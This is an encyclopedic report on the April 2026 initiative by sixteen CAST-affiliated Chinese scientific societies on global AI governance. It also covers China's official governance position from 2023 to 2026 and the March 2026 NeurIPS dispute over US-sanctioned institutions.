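# The April 2026 initiative of Chinese scientific societies on global AI governance

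## The sixteen organisations and the association behind them

On 13 April 2026, sixteen scientific organisations under the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the national federation of China's scientific societies, issued a joint text on artificial intelligence (AI). They called for an "open, fair, inclusive and effective" global system of AI governance in which all countries take part as equals and AI stays under human control. They also called for a new international body to work within the United Nations framework as part of this system. The state news agency Xinhua reported the text the same day in *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* (2026).

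The initiative's official English title, "Initiative of the Global Science and Technology Society on AI Governance", is misleading because no organisation of that name signed it. In the Chinese title, "global" modifies "AI governance", and the word for the authors is a general term for scientific associations. A closer translation would be "Initiative of Scientific Societies on Global AI Governance".

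Global AI governance means the rules, institutions and shared practices by which countries jointly steer AI and limit its risks, including treaties, technical standards and scientific panels at the United Nations. The phrase has had official standing in China since October 2023, when the government published its own Global AI Governance Initiative (*全球人工智能治理倡议*). In it, China's Foreign Ministry described AI governance as a task that all countries share, and welcomed help from companies, research institutes, civil organisations and individual citizens as well as governments. The societies' 2026 preamble repeats, word for word, that passage's phrase about joining forces to promote AI governance.

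Both documents are *changyi* (倡议), usually translated as "initiatives". The word covers proposals, appeals and calls to follow an example, and a school, a neighbourhood committee or a ministry can issue one. A *changyi* is not binding. The April 2026 text contains no deadlines, reporting duties or penalties, and its effect depends on whether other people take it up. Within hours, a CAST society for people who teach science to the young reposted CAST's release, *全球人工智能治理科技社团倡议* (2026), with a note urging science teachers to put the initiative's ideas into practice.

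### CAST and the Communist Party

CAST dates from September 1958, when a federation of natural science societies merged with an association for popularising science. It now has about two hundred national societies, a network of local associations down to county level, and branches in universities, hospitals and companies.

CAST is legally a "people's organisation" (*renmin tuanti*), a small category that includes the official trade union federation and the Women's Federation. These bodies are not ministries, but they are not independent of the state either. The Communist Party leads them, and they hold seats in the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the country's main political advisory body. In its charter, *中国科学技术协会章程* (2021), CAST calls itself a mass organisation of scientists and engineers under the Party's leadership, and a "bridge" between them and the Party and government.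 Article 4 puts a Party group in charge inside CAST to set its direction and make sure that it carries out the Party's policies. The 2021 charter was in force when the initiative came out, since a CAST congress amended it only on 10 July 2026, as Gao reported in *中国科协第十一次全国代表大会闭幕* (2026).

Formally, CAST's authority comes from its members. A national congress meets every five years and elects a national committee, which had 348 members after the July 2026 vote. The committee elects the president and a standing committee, and a secretariat under the standing committee handles daily business. But the secretariat's first secretary, He Junke, is also secretary of the Party group. In that second role, he chaired a meeting on 13 July on how to carry out the congress's decisions, which Gao covered in *中国科协党组研究深入学习宣传贯彻“科协十一大”精神工作* (2026).

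The presidency is the more public post. Wan Gang held it from 2016 until July 2026, including at the time of the initiative. His successor, Wang Guangqian, said on his election that CAST's service will follow wherever the Party's central work goes, according to Liu's *王光谦当选中国科协第十一届全国委员会主席* (2026). Xinhua's *中国科协第十一次全国代表大会举行第二次全体会议 蔡奇到会祝贺并代表党中央致词* (2026) reports that the Party leadership sent Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest body, to address the congress at which Wang was elected.

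The charter lists state appropriations first among the sources of income, followed by grants, donations, membership fees and earnings from affiliated enterprises and institutions. It gives no figures for their shares.

CAST influences scientists' careers through recognition, while most research funding comes from the National Natural Science Foundation and the ministries. It awards prizes to scientists and recommends them for talent programmes. It also recommends candidates for the title of academician, the highest in Chinese science, and in 2023 it issued ten prohibitions for that work, according to Caixin, in *人事观察｜中国科协换届 王光谦接替万钢任主席* (2026). Under Article 14 of the charter, CAST also organises its societies to take on work for the government: assessing technology, certifying engineers, drafting technical standards and nominating people for the national science prizes. The societies publish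 journals, which researchers need to appear in, and CAST helps to run a national effort to make Chinese journals world-class.

Political scientists often describe such arrangements as state corporatism. The state recognises an association, usually one for each field, and gives it money, standing and a say in policy. In return, the association informs its members of the state's aims and keeps them within the state's limits. This description fits CAST fairly well, which is why neither "government body" nor "non-governmental organisation" describes it well.

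### What a national society does

A national society brings together the specialists of one discipline. The China Computer Federation (CCF), founded in 1962, is among the best known. Its members are university computer scientists, engineers in technology companies and students. It holds conferences, publishes journals and gives prizes. It also grades the world's computing conferences and journals in a list that Chinese universities consult when they evaluate researchers. In late March 2026, three weeks before the initiative, it was the first large society to call for a boycott of NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, in a dispute over US sanctions.

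To join CAST, a national society needs at least 3,000 individual members under the 2023 membership rules (*中国科学技术协会团体会员管理办法*), up from 1,000 in the 2021 charter. It must be at least three years old, employ at least five dedicated staff and have had a lawful income of at least one million yuan (roughly 140,000 US dollars) in each of the last three years. It must also have a working Communist Party organisation, publish a scientific or popular science periodical and, in principle, award a prize.

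A society like CCF largely runs its own ordinary affairs. It is a legal person separate from CAST, is legally responsible for its own actions, and writes its own charter. Its members' congress meets every four or five years to elect the council and a supervisory board and approve the accounts. The council decides whether to open or close a branch, though under CAST's rules it must discuss the matter fully and keep a record. Member societies may also criticise CAST and apply for its project funding, and they give their own members access to prizes, talent programmes and posts in international organisations.

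The duties are heavier than those of a learned society in most other countries. The 2023 rules require every member to accept CAST's leadership, carry out its decisions and take on the tasks it assigns. A society must publicise the Party's policies and send CAST a report on its work every year. It must also give CAST the names of candidates for president, vice-president or secretary-general at least fifteen working days before changing any of these officers. If a society breaks the rules, CAST can summon it for a talk, order it to put things right, warn it or expel it. A society needs the approval of CAST's standing committee to leave. In 2018, after a Party inspection of CAST itself, CAST also ordered all its national societies to check their own finances and announced spot checks.

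A society therefore has real freedom to choose its officers, conferences and prizes, but much less once CAST has made a decision. The rules do not show how often CAST uses these powers, and a large society with its own income and a strong reputation abroad is probably harder to direct than a small one that depends on project grants.

CAST has also wanted its societies to be more active abroad for some years. In a policy paper issued after the October 2020 Party plenum, it complained that the societies had too little appeal, gave too little support to national strategy and were not international enough. In a single sentence, it asked them to take a deeper part in global science and technology governance and called for stronger Party leadership over them. Its rules for the societies, *中国科学技术协会全国学会组织通则* (2019), had already made advice to the Party and government one of their four main services.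 A joint text on global AI governance is the kind of work CAST asked for in these documents.

### The signatories

The reposted copy of CAST's release names only one of the drafters, the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese groups call for global AI governance framework* in the state newspaper China Daily, also names the Chinese Association of Automation, the Chinese Institute of Electronics and CCF. The full list is in a note at the end of another repost, *《全球人工智能治理科技社团倡议》正式发布*, which a federation of digital economy groups in Hangzhou published on the Chinese portal NetEase. This is a weak source for an official list, but it has the right number of names and includes all four that Jiang gave.

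| Field | Organisation | Name in the Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Chinese Association of Automation | 中国自动化学会 |
| Instruments | China Instrument and Control Society | 中国仪器仪表学会 |
| Graphics | China Graphics Society | 中国图学学会 |
| Electronics | Chinese Institute of Electronics | 中国电子学会 |
| Computing | China Computer Federation (CCF) | 中国计算机学会 |
| Communications | China Institute of Communications | 中国通信学会 |
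| Simulation | China Simulation Federation | 中国仿真学会 |
| Images | China Society of Image and Graphics | 中国图象图形学学会 |
| AI | Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence | 中国人工智能学会 |
| Command and control | Chinese Institute of Command and Control | 中国指挥与控制学会 |
| Cryptology | Chinese Association for Cryptologic Research | 中国密码学会 |
| Science policy | Chinese Association for Science of Science and S&T Policy Research | 中国科学学与科技政策研究会 |
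| Journal editing | China Editology Society of Science Periodicals | 中国科学技术期刊编辑学会 |
| Digital earth | International Society for Digital Earth | 国际数字地球协会 |
| Robotics | World Robot Cooperation Organization | 世界机器人合作组织 |
| Intelligent manufacturing | International Coalition of Intelligent Manufacturing | 国际智能制造联盟 |

Most of these are engineering societies, and many of their members build or use AI systems. Command and control, the study of how commanders direct forces and operations, has military roots, and cryptology has close ties to state security in every large country. The societies for science policy and for journal editors differ most from the rest, and the editors' society may account for the space the initiative gives to academic publishing. The list includes no society for law, medicine or philosophy, and no company or university.

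The last three names are international, so the press descriptions may not fit all sixteen organisations. Xinhua wrote of 16 societies "affiliated with" CAST, and Jiang of 16 "Chinese" associations. The Chinese release uses a neutral word, *danwei* (单位), meaning "units" or "organisations". The International Society for Digital Earth, which promotes the use of satellite and map data to model the planet, has its secretariat in Beijing, at an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The list gives no headquarters or officers for the robotics and manufacturing bodies.

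Article 16 of CAST's charter gives it the task of promoting the founding of international scientific organisations, and under the 2023 rules it supports member societies that start one. Some or all of the three international signatories may have begun this way. An organisation founded like this can have foreign members and a foreign president and still depend on Chinese hosts for its office and staff. In any case, the three signatures are weak evidence of support from outside China, since nothing in the release indicates that foreign members voted or were consulted.

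### Who organised the drafting

According to CAST's release, the sixteen organisations drafted the text jointly "under the organisation of" CAST (在中国科协组织下), with the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence named first. The English reports do not mention that CAST convened the drafters. Xinhua presented the initiative as the joint act of several scientific groups, and Jiang cited CAST only as the publisher of a news release.

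Two short digests in English name a different organiser. Digital Watch wrote in *China science groups release global AI governance initiative* that the science policy society organised the release, and CADE wrote in *Chinese science organisations release global AI governance initiative* that the same society coordinated the initiative. The digests cover the same points in nearly the same order and cite the same two Tsinghua University professors, Liang Zheng and Cui Yong, so they probably share a source and count as one piece of evidence.

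Both accounts can be true, because Digital Watch linked the science policy society to the release of the text, while CAST's statement concerns the drafting. CAST may have convened the sixteen organisations and left the launch, or the expert comments that accompanied it, to the science policy society. Where the accounts conflict, CAST's is the better guide, because CAST took part in the work and its statement appears in the same words in two separate reposts.

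CAST did not sign the initiative. But the thirteen national societies that signed belong to CAST and have to accept its assignments, which makes it less clear how far they were speaking for themselves. No published document shows that CAST ordered anyone to sign, and it would hardly have needed to, since the text is so close to the government's position.

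## China's official position on global AI governance, 2023 to early 2026

The government position that the societies restate dates from 18 October 2023, when President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing. The forum is a meeting of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Over the next two and a half years, Chinese officials presented the initiative at a British summit, the UN General Assembly and an annual conference in Shanghai. They also added plans for training and infrastructure, and proposed a new international organisation.

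### The 2023 government initiative

The short text consists of a preamble and eleven paragraphs, which mostly set out what countries in general should do. The official English version is the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), but the Foreign Ministry's Chinese original is sharper in a few places.

In the paragraph with the most political weight, the government says that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". The words "social system" matter to a one-party state because they rule out making democracy a condition for access to the technology. The government also asks countries to share knowledge and release AI technology under open-source terms. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, as well as technological monopolies and "unilateral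 coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. Chinese diplomats use the last phrase for sanctions and export controls that a country imposes without UN approval. In the Chinese text, the word "malicious" (恶意) describes both the obstruction and the disruption, but the translators left it out both times.

On sovereignty, the government wants anyone who supplies AI products or services to another country to obey that country's laws and, in the Chinese version, to accept its jurisdiction. It also says nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' internal affairs and "social order". Such a rule would protect citizens from foreign propaganda, but it would also give a government grounds to object to a foreign chatbot that answers questions its censors would block.

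In the only sentence on military AI, the government said that all countries, "especially major countries", should take a prudent and responsible attitude to developing and using it. The government did not propose a ban or limit on particular weapons, or ask that a human decide each use of force.

For civilian AI, it proposed testing and assessing systems by level of risk, with stricter management at higher levels and rules that regulators can revise quickly. It also called on developers to make their systems easier to explain and predict, and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The text does not define the risk levels or specify who would assess them, though China's regulators have since supplied some of these details in domestic frameworks. Shorter paragraphs cover privacy, discrimination, ethics review and using AI to guard against AI risks.

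In the last paragraph, China calls for developing countries to have more representation in AI governance, and for richer countries to help them close the gap in technology and in the capacity to regulate it. China also supports "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". The government thus committed itself in 2023 to talks about an institution, without specifying the institution's powers, members or budget.

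### Bletchley and the United Nations

Two weeks after Xi's announcement, China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter on Chinese policy and research, China signed the Bletchley Declaration along with 27 other countries and the European Union. The signatories resolved to support an international network of research on the safety of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and to continue a global dialogue. They also acknowledged that such models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. This was a stronger statement of the risks than China's own 2023 initiative, which had mentioned only "unpredictable risks".

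Wu also presented the Chinese position at the summit. CGTN (2023), the state broadcaster's international channel, quoted him on the equal right of all countries to develop and use AI. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) reported that the Chinese delegation also asked for more representation for developing countries. The declaration was non-binding and created no institution, so China could sign it without giving up its preference for the UN.

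That preference took a more practical form on 1 July 2024, when the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity building. The resolution calls on richer countries and international organisations to help poorer countries acquire the training, equipment, data and institutions they need to use and regulate AI. Like most General Assembly resolutions, it is a recommendation, but it passed by consensus and with US support. In a 2025 speech in Shanghai, deputy foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu called it part of "a good basis" for a global framework (Ma 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*).

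Three days after the vote, the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai issued the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance. China (2025) reproduced it in full, together with the 2023 initiative and two later plans, in a document submitted to a UN commission on science and technology. The declaration is worded as a joint pledge ("we agree to"), but the published text does not list the countries that agreed. Its main addition was to describe the UN as "the main channel" for AI governance, a phrase that Chinese officials have repeated since. It also added passages on AI's effect on employment, on public consultation about AI decisions, and against "discriminatory and exclusive data training".

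In September 2024, China and Zambia hosted a high-level meeting at the UN in New York on how to carry out the resolution, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Attends the High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building* (2024). Two days later the Chinese government published its own AI Capacity-Building Action Plan, which has five goals (infrastructure, industrial use, education, data and safety) and ten promises of Chinese action. Most are offers to cooperate, such as joint laboratories or shared teaching materials. One promise that can be checked is to hold ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. The government had asked others for restraint in 2023, and the plan added offers of cooperation and training.

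At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, around 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused (Gong 2025, *AI an Inclusive Tool for Global Development*). This changed the diplomatic setting, because China could now cite an international AI statement that the United States had refused to sign.

### The 2025 Action Plan

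On 26 July 2025, three days after the White House released *America's AI Action Plan*, the World AI Conference published the Global AI Governance Action Plan. The conference was the formal issuer, as it had been for the Shanghai Declaration. Ma thanked "all countries" for contributing to the plan's adoption, but the published text does not name them. The Foreign Ministry posted the plan the same day (*Global AI Governance Action Plan*, 2025), and China later gave it to the UN commission as part of its national contribution. In practice, the plan is a statement of Chinese policy that other countries may join.

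The plan has thirteen points and calls on "all parties" to act: governments, international organisations, companies, research institutes, social organisations and individuals.

| Point | Subject | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opportunities | Faster digital infrastructure and wider use of AI for development |
| 2 | Innovation | Platforms for scientific cooperation, coordinated regulation, fewer technology barriers |
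| 3 | Industry | AI in manufacturing, health, education, farming, self-driving vehicles and cities |
| 4 | Infrastructure | Clean power, networks and data centres, common standards for computing power, help for developing countries |
| 5 | Open ecosystem | Cross-border open-source communities with safety guidelines, open flow of "non-sensitive" technology |
| 6 | Data | Lawful flow of data between countries, shared datasets, protection of privacy |
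| 7 | Energy and environment | Standards for energy and water efficiency, low-power chips, efficient algorithms |
| 8 | Standards | Technical standards through the existing international standards bodies |
| 9 | Public sector | Early use of reliable AI in public services, with regular safety assessments |
| 10 | Safety | Risk assessment and testing, tiered management, shared threat information, emergency response, traceable AI services |
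| 11 | United Nations | Delivery of the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, early start for a UN scientific panel and a UN dialogue on AI |
| 12 | Capacity building | Joint laboratories, training, datasets and mutual recognition of safety assessments, with the leading AI countries helping the rest |
| 13 | Participation | Forums where companies, think tanks, researchers and regulators from different countries can meet |

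Most of the points are about building AI and spreading its use. Only one is devoted to safety, although it goes further than the 2023 text. The proposals to share information about threats and prepare for emergencies are new, as is the proposal in point 12 that countries recognise one another's safety assessments. A full point covers energy and water use, which the 2023 text did not mention. The request for open technology has a large exception, since every government, including China's, can decide for itself which resources are "sensitive".

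The Action Plan leaves out the 2023 initiative's objections to exclusive groups and unilateral coercive measures, its language on military AI, and its call to discuss an international institution to govern AI. Point 11 instead supports a panel of scientists and a regular dialogue among governments, two smaller UN mechanisms that were already under negotiation. The drafters may have softened the text so that more countries could accept it. The most combative language in the Chinese position stayed in the 2023 initiative, which remained the government's reference text.

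### The proposal for WAICO and the months after it

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) when he opened the Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025, and Ma explained the proposal that afternoon. WAICO would match countries that need AI with suppliers, remove barriers between them, and help developing countries build capacity. It would also bring national development strategies, rules and technical standards closer together, and a shared framework would "gradually" form from this. China was considering Shanghai for the headquarters and would discuss the arrangements with countries interested in joining.

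The WAICO that Ma described was a cooperation agency, separate from the UN, with no power to inspect laboratories or license models. Ma promised that it would follow the UN Charter and "complement" the UN's work. This was a looser tie than in the 2023 initiative, under which talks about an institution were to take place within the UN framework. From this point China had two institutional proposals: a governing body under the UN, for which it had given no details, and a cooperation organisation of its own design, with a proposed host city. WAICO got its founding agreement a year later, while the UN mechanisms developed separately.

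In September 2025 Xi presented a Global Governance Initiative at a summit of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional group that includes China, Russia and India. The initiative sets out principles for international institutions in general. On 23 September China put forward an AI Plus International Cooperation Initiative to promote the use of AI across industries in other countries. On 25 September, at the launch of the UN dialogue in New York, Ma applied Xi's principles to AI. The text of his speech, Ma (2025), *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, lists them as sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and real action. Ma hoped that WAICO and the UN dialogue would reinforce each other. In November Xi put the WAICO proposal to Asian and Pacific leaders at their annual summit in South Korea.

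The last official statements before the societies' text came in March 2026, at the yearly session of the national legislature. The draft Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 repeated the commitment to set up a global AI cooperation organisation, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). The annual government work report mentioned AI governance for the first time. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) reviewed the plan's thirty mentions of AI and found "no significant shift" on international governance. The societies therefore had a settled official position to restate five weeks later.

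### How "inclusive" joined the slogan

In April 2026 the societies called for an "open, fair, inclusive and effective" system. The government had used three of these words in 2023, in the phrase 开放、公正、有效 ("open, fair, effective"), but to describe governing "mechanisms" (机制), not yet a "system" (体系). The official English translation is "open, fair, and efficient", but "effective" is closer to the Chinese, and *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway* (Gale and Xing, 2023) uses it in reporting Wu's speech at Bletchley.

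The word "inclusive" entered China's position gradually. The UN resolution of July 2024 calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. Li Qiang used a similar phrase that week, "open, fair and nondiscriminatory", according to China Daily's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024). In September foreign minister Wang Yi asked for an inclusive governance mechanism within the UN, as the newsletter Geopolitechs reported, and the capacity-building plan listed inclusiveness (包容) among its principles. By July 2025 the word was in the title of the Action Plan's last point and in the plan's preamble, as part of a list of adjectives borrowed from the UN's Global Digital Compact. Part of the slogan therefore seems to have come from UN diplomatic language.

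Officials moved from three words to four gradually. In September 2024 the Foreign Ministry still wanted an "open, just and effective" mechanism for military AI, according to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024). "Just" is only another translation of 公正. A year later, Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance still used the three-word form in *Advancing global AI governance through joint endeavors* (2025).

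The first official use of the full four-word form is uncertain. It does not appear in the 2023 initiative, the Shanghai Declaration, the capacity-building plan or the Action Plan. The earliest clear case is CAST's release of 13 April 2026, which puts the four words directly after a mention of the 2023 initiative, so a reader would take them for a quotation from it. The drafters may have found the phrase in an earlier speech or report, since societies of this kind rarely coin slogans for the state. The phrase did not become a fixed formula afterwards. By July 2026 Xi was calling for a "just and equitable" system, a phrase from the title of a speech that the Foreign Ministry cited in *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026).

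### Why China takes this position

Chinese officials and scholars usually begin with inequality. A few countries and companies hold most of the world's computing power, data and advanced models, and everyone else depends on them. Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from Fudan University, warned that developing countries could long remain suppliers of data, buyers of products and followers of other people's rules. Such countries may see access to a working model in their own language as more urgent than a debate about the dangers of the most advanced models.

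One argument for the UN is that nearly every country is a member and has one vote in the General Assembly, so rules made there have a better claim to represent the world than rules made by a small group of rich democracies. Ma told the New York meeting that AI governance must not become the "exclusive purview of wealthy nations". Wang Yi objected to standards based on "a single set of values", which he thought would only create divisions. *China shaping AI governance mechanism* (Liang, 2025) argues on practical grounds that no country can manage AI's cross-border risks alone, and gives deepfakes, fraud and autonomous weapons as examples.

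Many analysts outside China accept that the inequality is real but think the position also serves China in its rivalry with the United States. They see it as a response to US export controls and a bid for support in developing countries. *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), published by ANSI, the US coordinator of technical standards, gives a mild version of this view, saying that the 2025 plan reflects China's ambition to shape governance "amid intensifying technological competition".

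The dates and the wording give this reading some support. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and tightened the rules on 17 October 2023, the day before Xi's announcement. The initiative came too soon after the second round to be a reply to it, but it could have been a reply to the first, which was a year old by then. The government most likely had the chip restrictions chiefly in mind when it opposed "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. The audience also fits this reading, since Xi chose the Belt and Road Forum for the launch and developing countries have a large majority in the General Assembly.

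Chinese replies acknowledge that export controls matter. In the commentary *China's vision for global AI governance*, Xiao (2026), a vice dean at Tsinghua University, lists controls on advanced chips among the causes of a new digital divide, but grants that every country has legitimate security concerns. Xiao objects to the use of governance as an instrument of "technological containment". Yao adds that technology alliances and export controls leave small and medium-sized countries with fewer choices and higher costs, so the complaint is not China's alone. In June 2026, when a reporter asked about the idea of a Chinese-American AI race, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning answered that AI should not become a field of confrontation between major powers, according to *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation* (Zhao, 2026).

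Both explanations are probably true. A government can believe that poor countries need more access to AI and also expect to supply it. Yao's report gives the example of a Malaysian company that runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and the open models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Yao presents this as a step towards national autonomy. A sceptic would call it dependence on a different supplier, a danger Yao also warns about in general terms.

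China's own export controls test whether it follows this position even when doing so is against its interests. In October 2025 Beijing announced wide new controls on rare earths, metals needed to make chips, with case-by-case review of exports for advanced chips and for AI research with potential military uses. It suspended the new rules a month later under a truce with Washington. Chinese officials defended the rules as lawful and necessary for national security, just as American officials defend their controls on chips.

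## The March 2026 dispute over sanctioned institutions at NeurIPS

In March 2026 the argument over unilateral sanctions spread from chips and rare earths to scientific papers, beginning at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). NeurIPS is an annual meeting that dates from 1987 and belongs to a non-profit foundation in California. AI researchers publish mainly at conferences rather than in journals, and NeurIPS is one of the three most competitive, along with ICML and ICLR. In 2025 it accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions, or about a quarter (NeurIPS, 2025). Universities and companies treat accepted papers as proof of ability, so a rule about who may submit affects careers as well as science.

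### From the handbook to the apology

On 23 March the organisers published their handbook for authors and reviewers. The blog analysis *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026) preserves the original clause, in which the foundation told authors that US law forbade it to provide "services", including peer review, editing and publishing, to people who represent sanctioned institutions. It would therefore not accept their papers. The foundation linked to a search tool from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, instead of naming the institutions. The tool searches several lists at once, and their legal effects differ greatly. An author from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei who searched for the company's name would have found a match.

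Reports differ on how new this was. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) described it as the first time NeurIPS had explicitly tied submissions to sanctions. Eduardo Baptista of Reuters called it an expansion of an earlier, narrower ban. Both may be right if the foundation had previously applied the narrower ban without explicitly telling authors about it.

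CCF responded on 25 March with a statement reproduced in Guangming Daily's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (2026). CCF accused NeurIPS of politicising academic exchange and demanded equal submission rights for all institutions. It asked every computer scientist in China to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and to refuse all academic service for it, chiefly reviewing. CCF said it would remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences and journals if NeurIPS did not promptly correct the mistake. This was the most serious threat anyone made in the dispute, because the list carries weight in Chinese universities.

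*NeurIPS Reverses Policy Excluding US-Sanctioned Entities After Boycott Calls* (2026) reports that two more of the sixteen organisations that later signed the initiative, the Chinese Association of Automation and the China Society of Image and Graphics, also called for a boycott. The article is unsigned and cites a Reddit post for part of its account, so it is less certain that these two societies took part than that CCF did.

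Individual researchers both inside and outside China objected. Two at the Chinese company Tencent declined senior roles at the conference, according to an AI-generated digest that Caixin attached to its report. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no tie to a listed institution, announced on 26 March that she would not referee for NeurIPS that year. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) quotes her calling the policy "absurd". The American neuroscientist Anthony Zador told the same magazine that the original rule would have been "pointless and self-destructive".

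On 26 March, CAST condemned the conference for bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange, according to *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026). On 27 March it added sanctions of its own. According to the English version of its *Statement* (2026), CAST would accept no more applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026, and would instead spend the money on Chinese conferences or on international ones that respect the rights of Chinese scholars. It would also stop recognising NeurIPS 2026 papers as "representative achievements", the few best works that scholars submit when they apply for CAST's projects.

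CAST then qualified the second measure by saying it would still recognise the academic influence of a NeurIPS paper if the relevant national society had evaluated it fairly. A society such as CCF could restore the credit that CAST had withdrawn, but CCF was leading the boycott at the time. The measure also applied only to CAST's own projects. CAST's statement does not extend it to tenure reviews or university rankings, although *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* argues that it directly affects both. Since most research money comes from elsewhere, scholars probably lost little in practice, and the measure mattered more as a political signal from a Party-led body.

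Yicai Global (2026) reported CAST's measures at 11:06 on 27 March, which was the evening of the 26th in California. NeurIPS had posted a vague reply on X on 26 March, and it apologised on the 27th. In its full explanation, which was still on its home page in November, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers. They had linked to a tool that covers many more restrictions than the foundation has to follow. The explanation distinguishes the foundation, which took responsibility for the error, from the year's organising committee, which was "particularly saddened" to learn of it.

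The foundation narrowed the rule but did not drop it. According to a separate page, NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, the foundation still refuses papers from anyone on the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDN list) and from any person or institution that it "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with" a listed party. Everyone else may submit. The page wrongly places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury, and the revised handbook, NeurIPS (2026), repeats the mistake in its link to "State Department Guidelines".

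Baptista noted that the reversal came soon after CAST's announcement, which suggests that pressure from the boycott mattered. But the foundation was also correcting a legal error, and the reversal was easy because it gave up nothing that the law required.

### What US sanctions law requires

The legal basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 statute under which the president can freeze property and forbid transactions after declaring a national emergency. It binds "US persons", including organisations set up under US law. The NeurIPS foundation is one of these, so moving the conference to Sydney does not free it from the rules. Some researchers proposed moving the foundation itself abroad.

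What a US organisation may do depends on the list. Press reports on the dispute mixed up three of them:

| List | Kept by | Effect on a US organisation |
|---|---|---|
| SDN list | Treasury | It must freeze the listed party's assets and may not deal with it or provide it with services |
| Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies list | Treasury | It may not trade in the listed company's publicly traded securities |
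| Entity List | Commerce Department | It needs a licence to export certain US goods, software and technology to the listed party |

Only the SDN list could justify turning away a paper. The ban on securities trading does not prevent a US foundation from reviewing the work of a company's engineers. The error arose mainly because the original link led to a tool that showed SDNs and the securities list together.

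Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC are on the securities list, not the SDN list. President Biden named both in the annex to an executive order in June 2021, together with the camera maker Hikvision, and the Treasury added the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii that December. Caixin's machine-written digest wrongly puts all five on the SDN list. Huawei's past sponsorship of NeurIPS, which Reuters mentions, also suggests that it was not an SDN, because a US foundation could not lawfully have taken its money if it had been. The correction narrowed the rule to SDNs, so it let Huawei, SMIC and the others back in.

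The remaining ban still affects some Chinese organisations. Tang puts the number of Chinese entities on the SDN list at about 873. The Treasury uses the list to penalise trade with Iran, support for Russia's war in Ukraine and much else, so the magazine The Wire China is too narrow in describing it as a list for drug traffickers and terrorist groups. According to Caixin's digest, no Chinese university was on it in late March. The ban probably matters more to researchers outside China, such as those at Skoltech, a Moscow university active in machine learning that the US government put on the list in August 2022.

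The word "affiliated" adds to the uncertainty. The Treasury automatically extends its SDN restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties. NeurIPS's wording has no such threshold, so a cautious organiser could apply it to a visiting student or to a laboratory in which a listed party holds a minority stake.

It is also unclear whether peer review is a "service". NeurIPS treats it as one and says that providing it to an SDN is "strictly prohibited", but no court has ruled on the point, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*. The nearest case is a 2024 settlement with a group that organises political conferences. In it, OFAC accepted that letting a sanctioned person speak at a public event need not be a prohibited service, but set narrow conditions, including that no money change hands and that the organisers give no technical assistance. Peer review goes further than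 providing a platform, because reviewers tell authors how to improve their work.

Congress, however, has exempted "information or informational materials" from the president's powers under the act so that books, films and articles can keep moving across borders. The exemption clearly covers a finished paper. It is less clear whether it covers work that authors and editors are still changing, because it protects the circulation of existing material and not the services that go into making it. A reviewer who only accepts or rejects a paper seems to be covered, but it is harder to say whether one who asks for new experiments is.

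OFAC itself leaned towards the generous reading in 2004. It had earlier ruled that journals, including those of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a large American publisher of engineering research, needed government permission to edit papers from countries under US embargo. It then reversed that ruling, so IEEE journals could go on reviewing and copy-editing papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan, according to The Transmitter. Substantial rewriting or joint authorship could still count as a prohibited service, according to Caixin's digest. The 2004 decision concerned authors in embargoed countries rather than SDNs, so it does not settle the NeurIPS question, but it weakens the claim that the law plainly forbids peer review.

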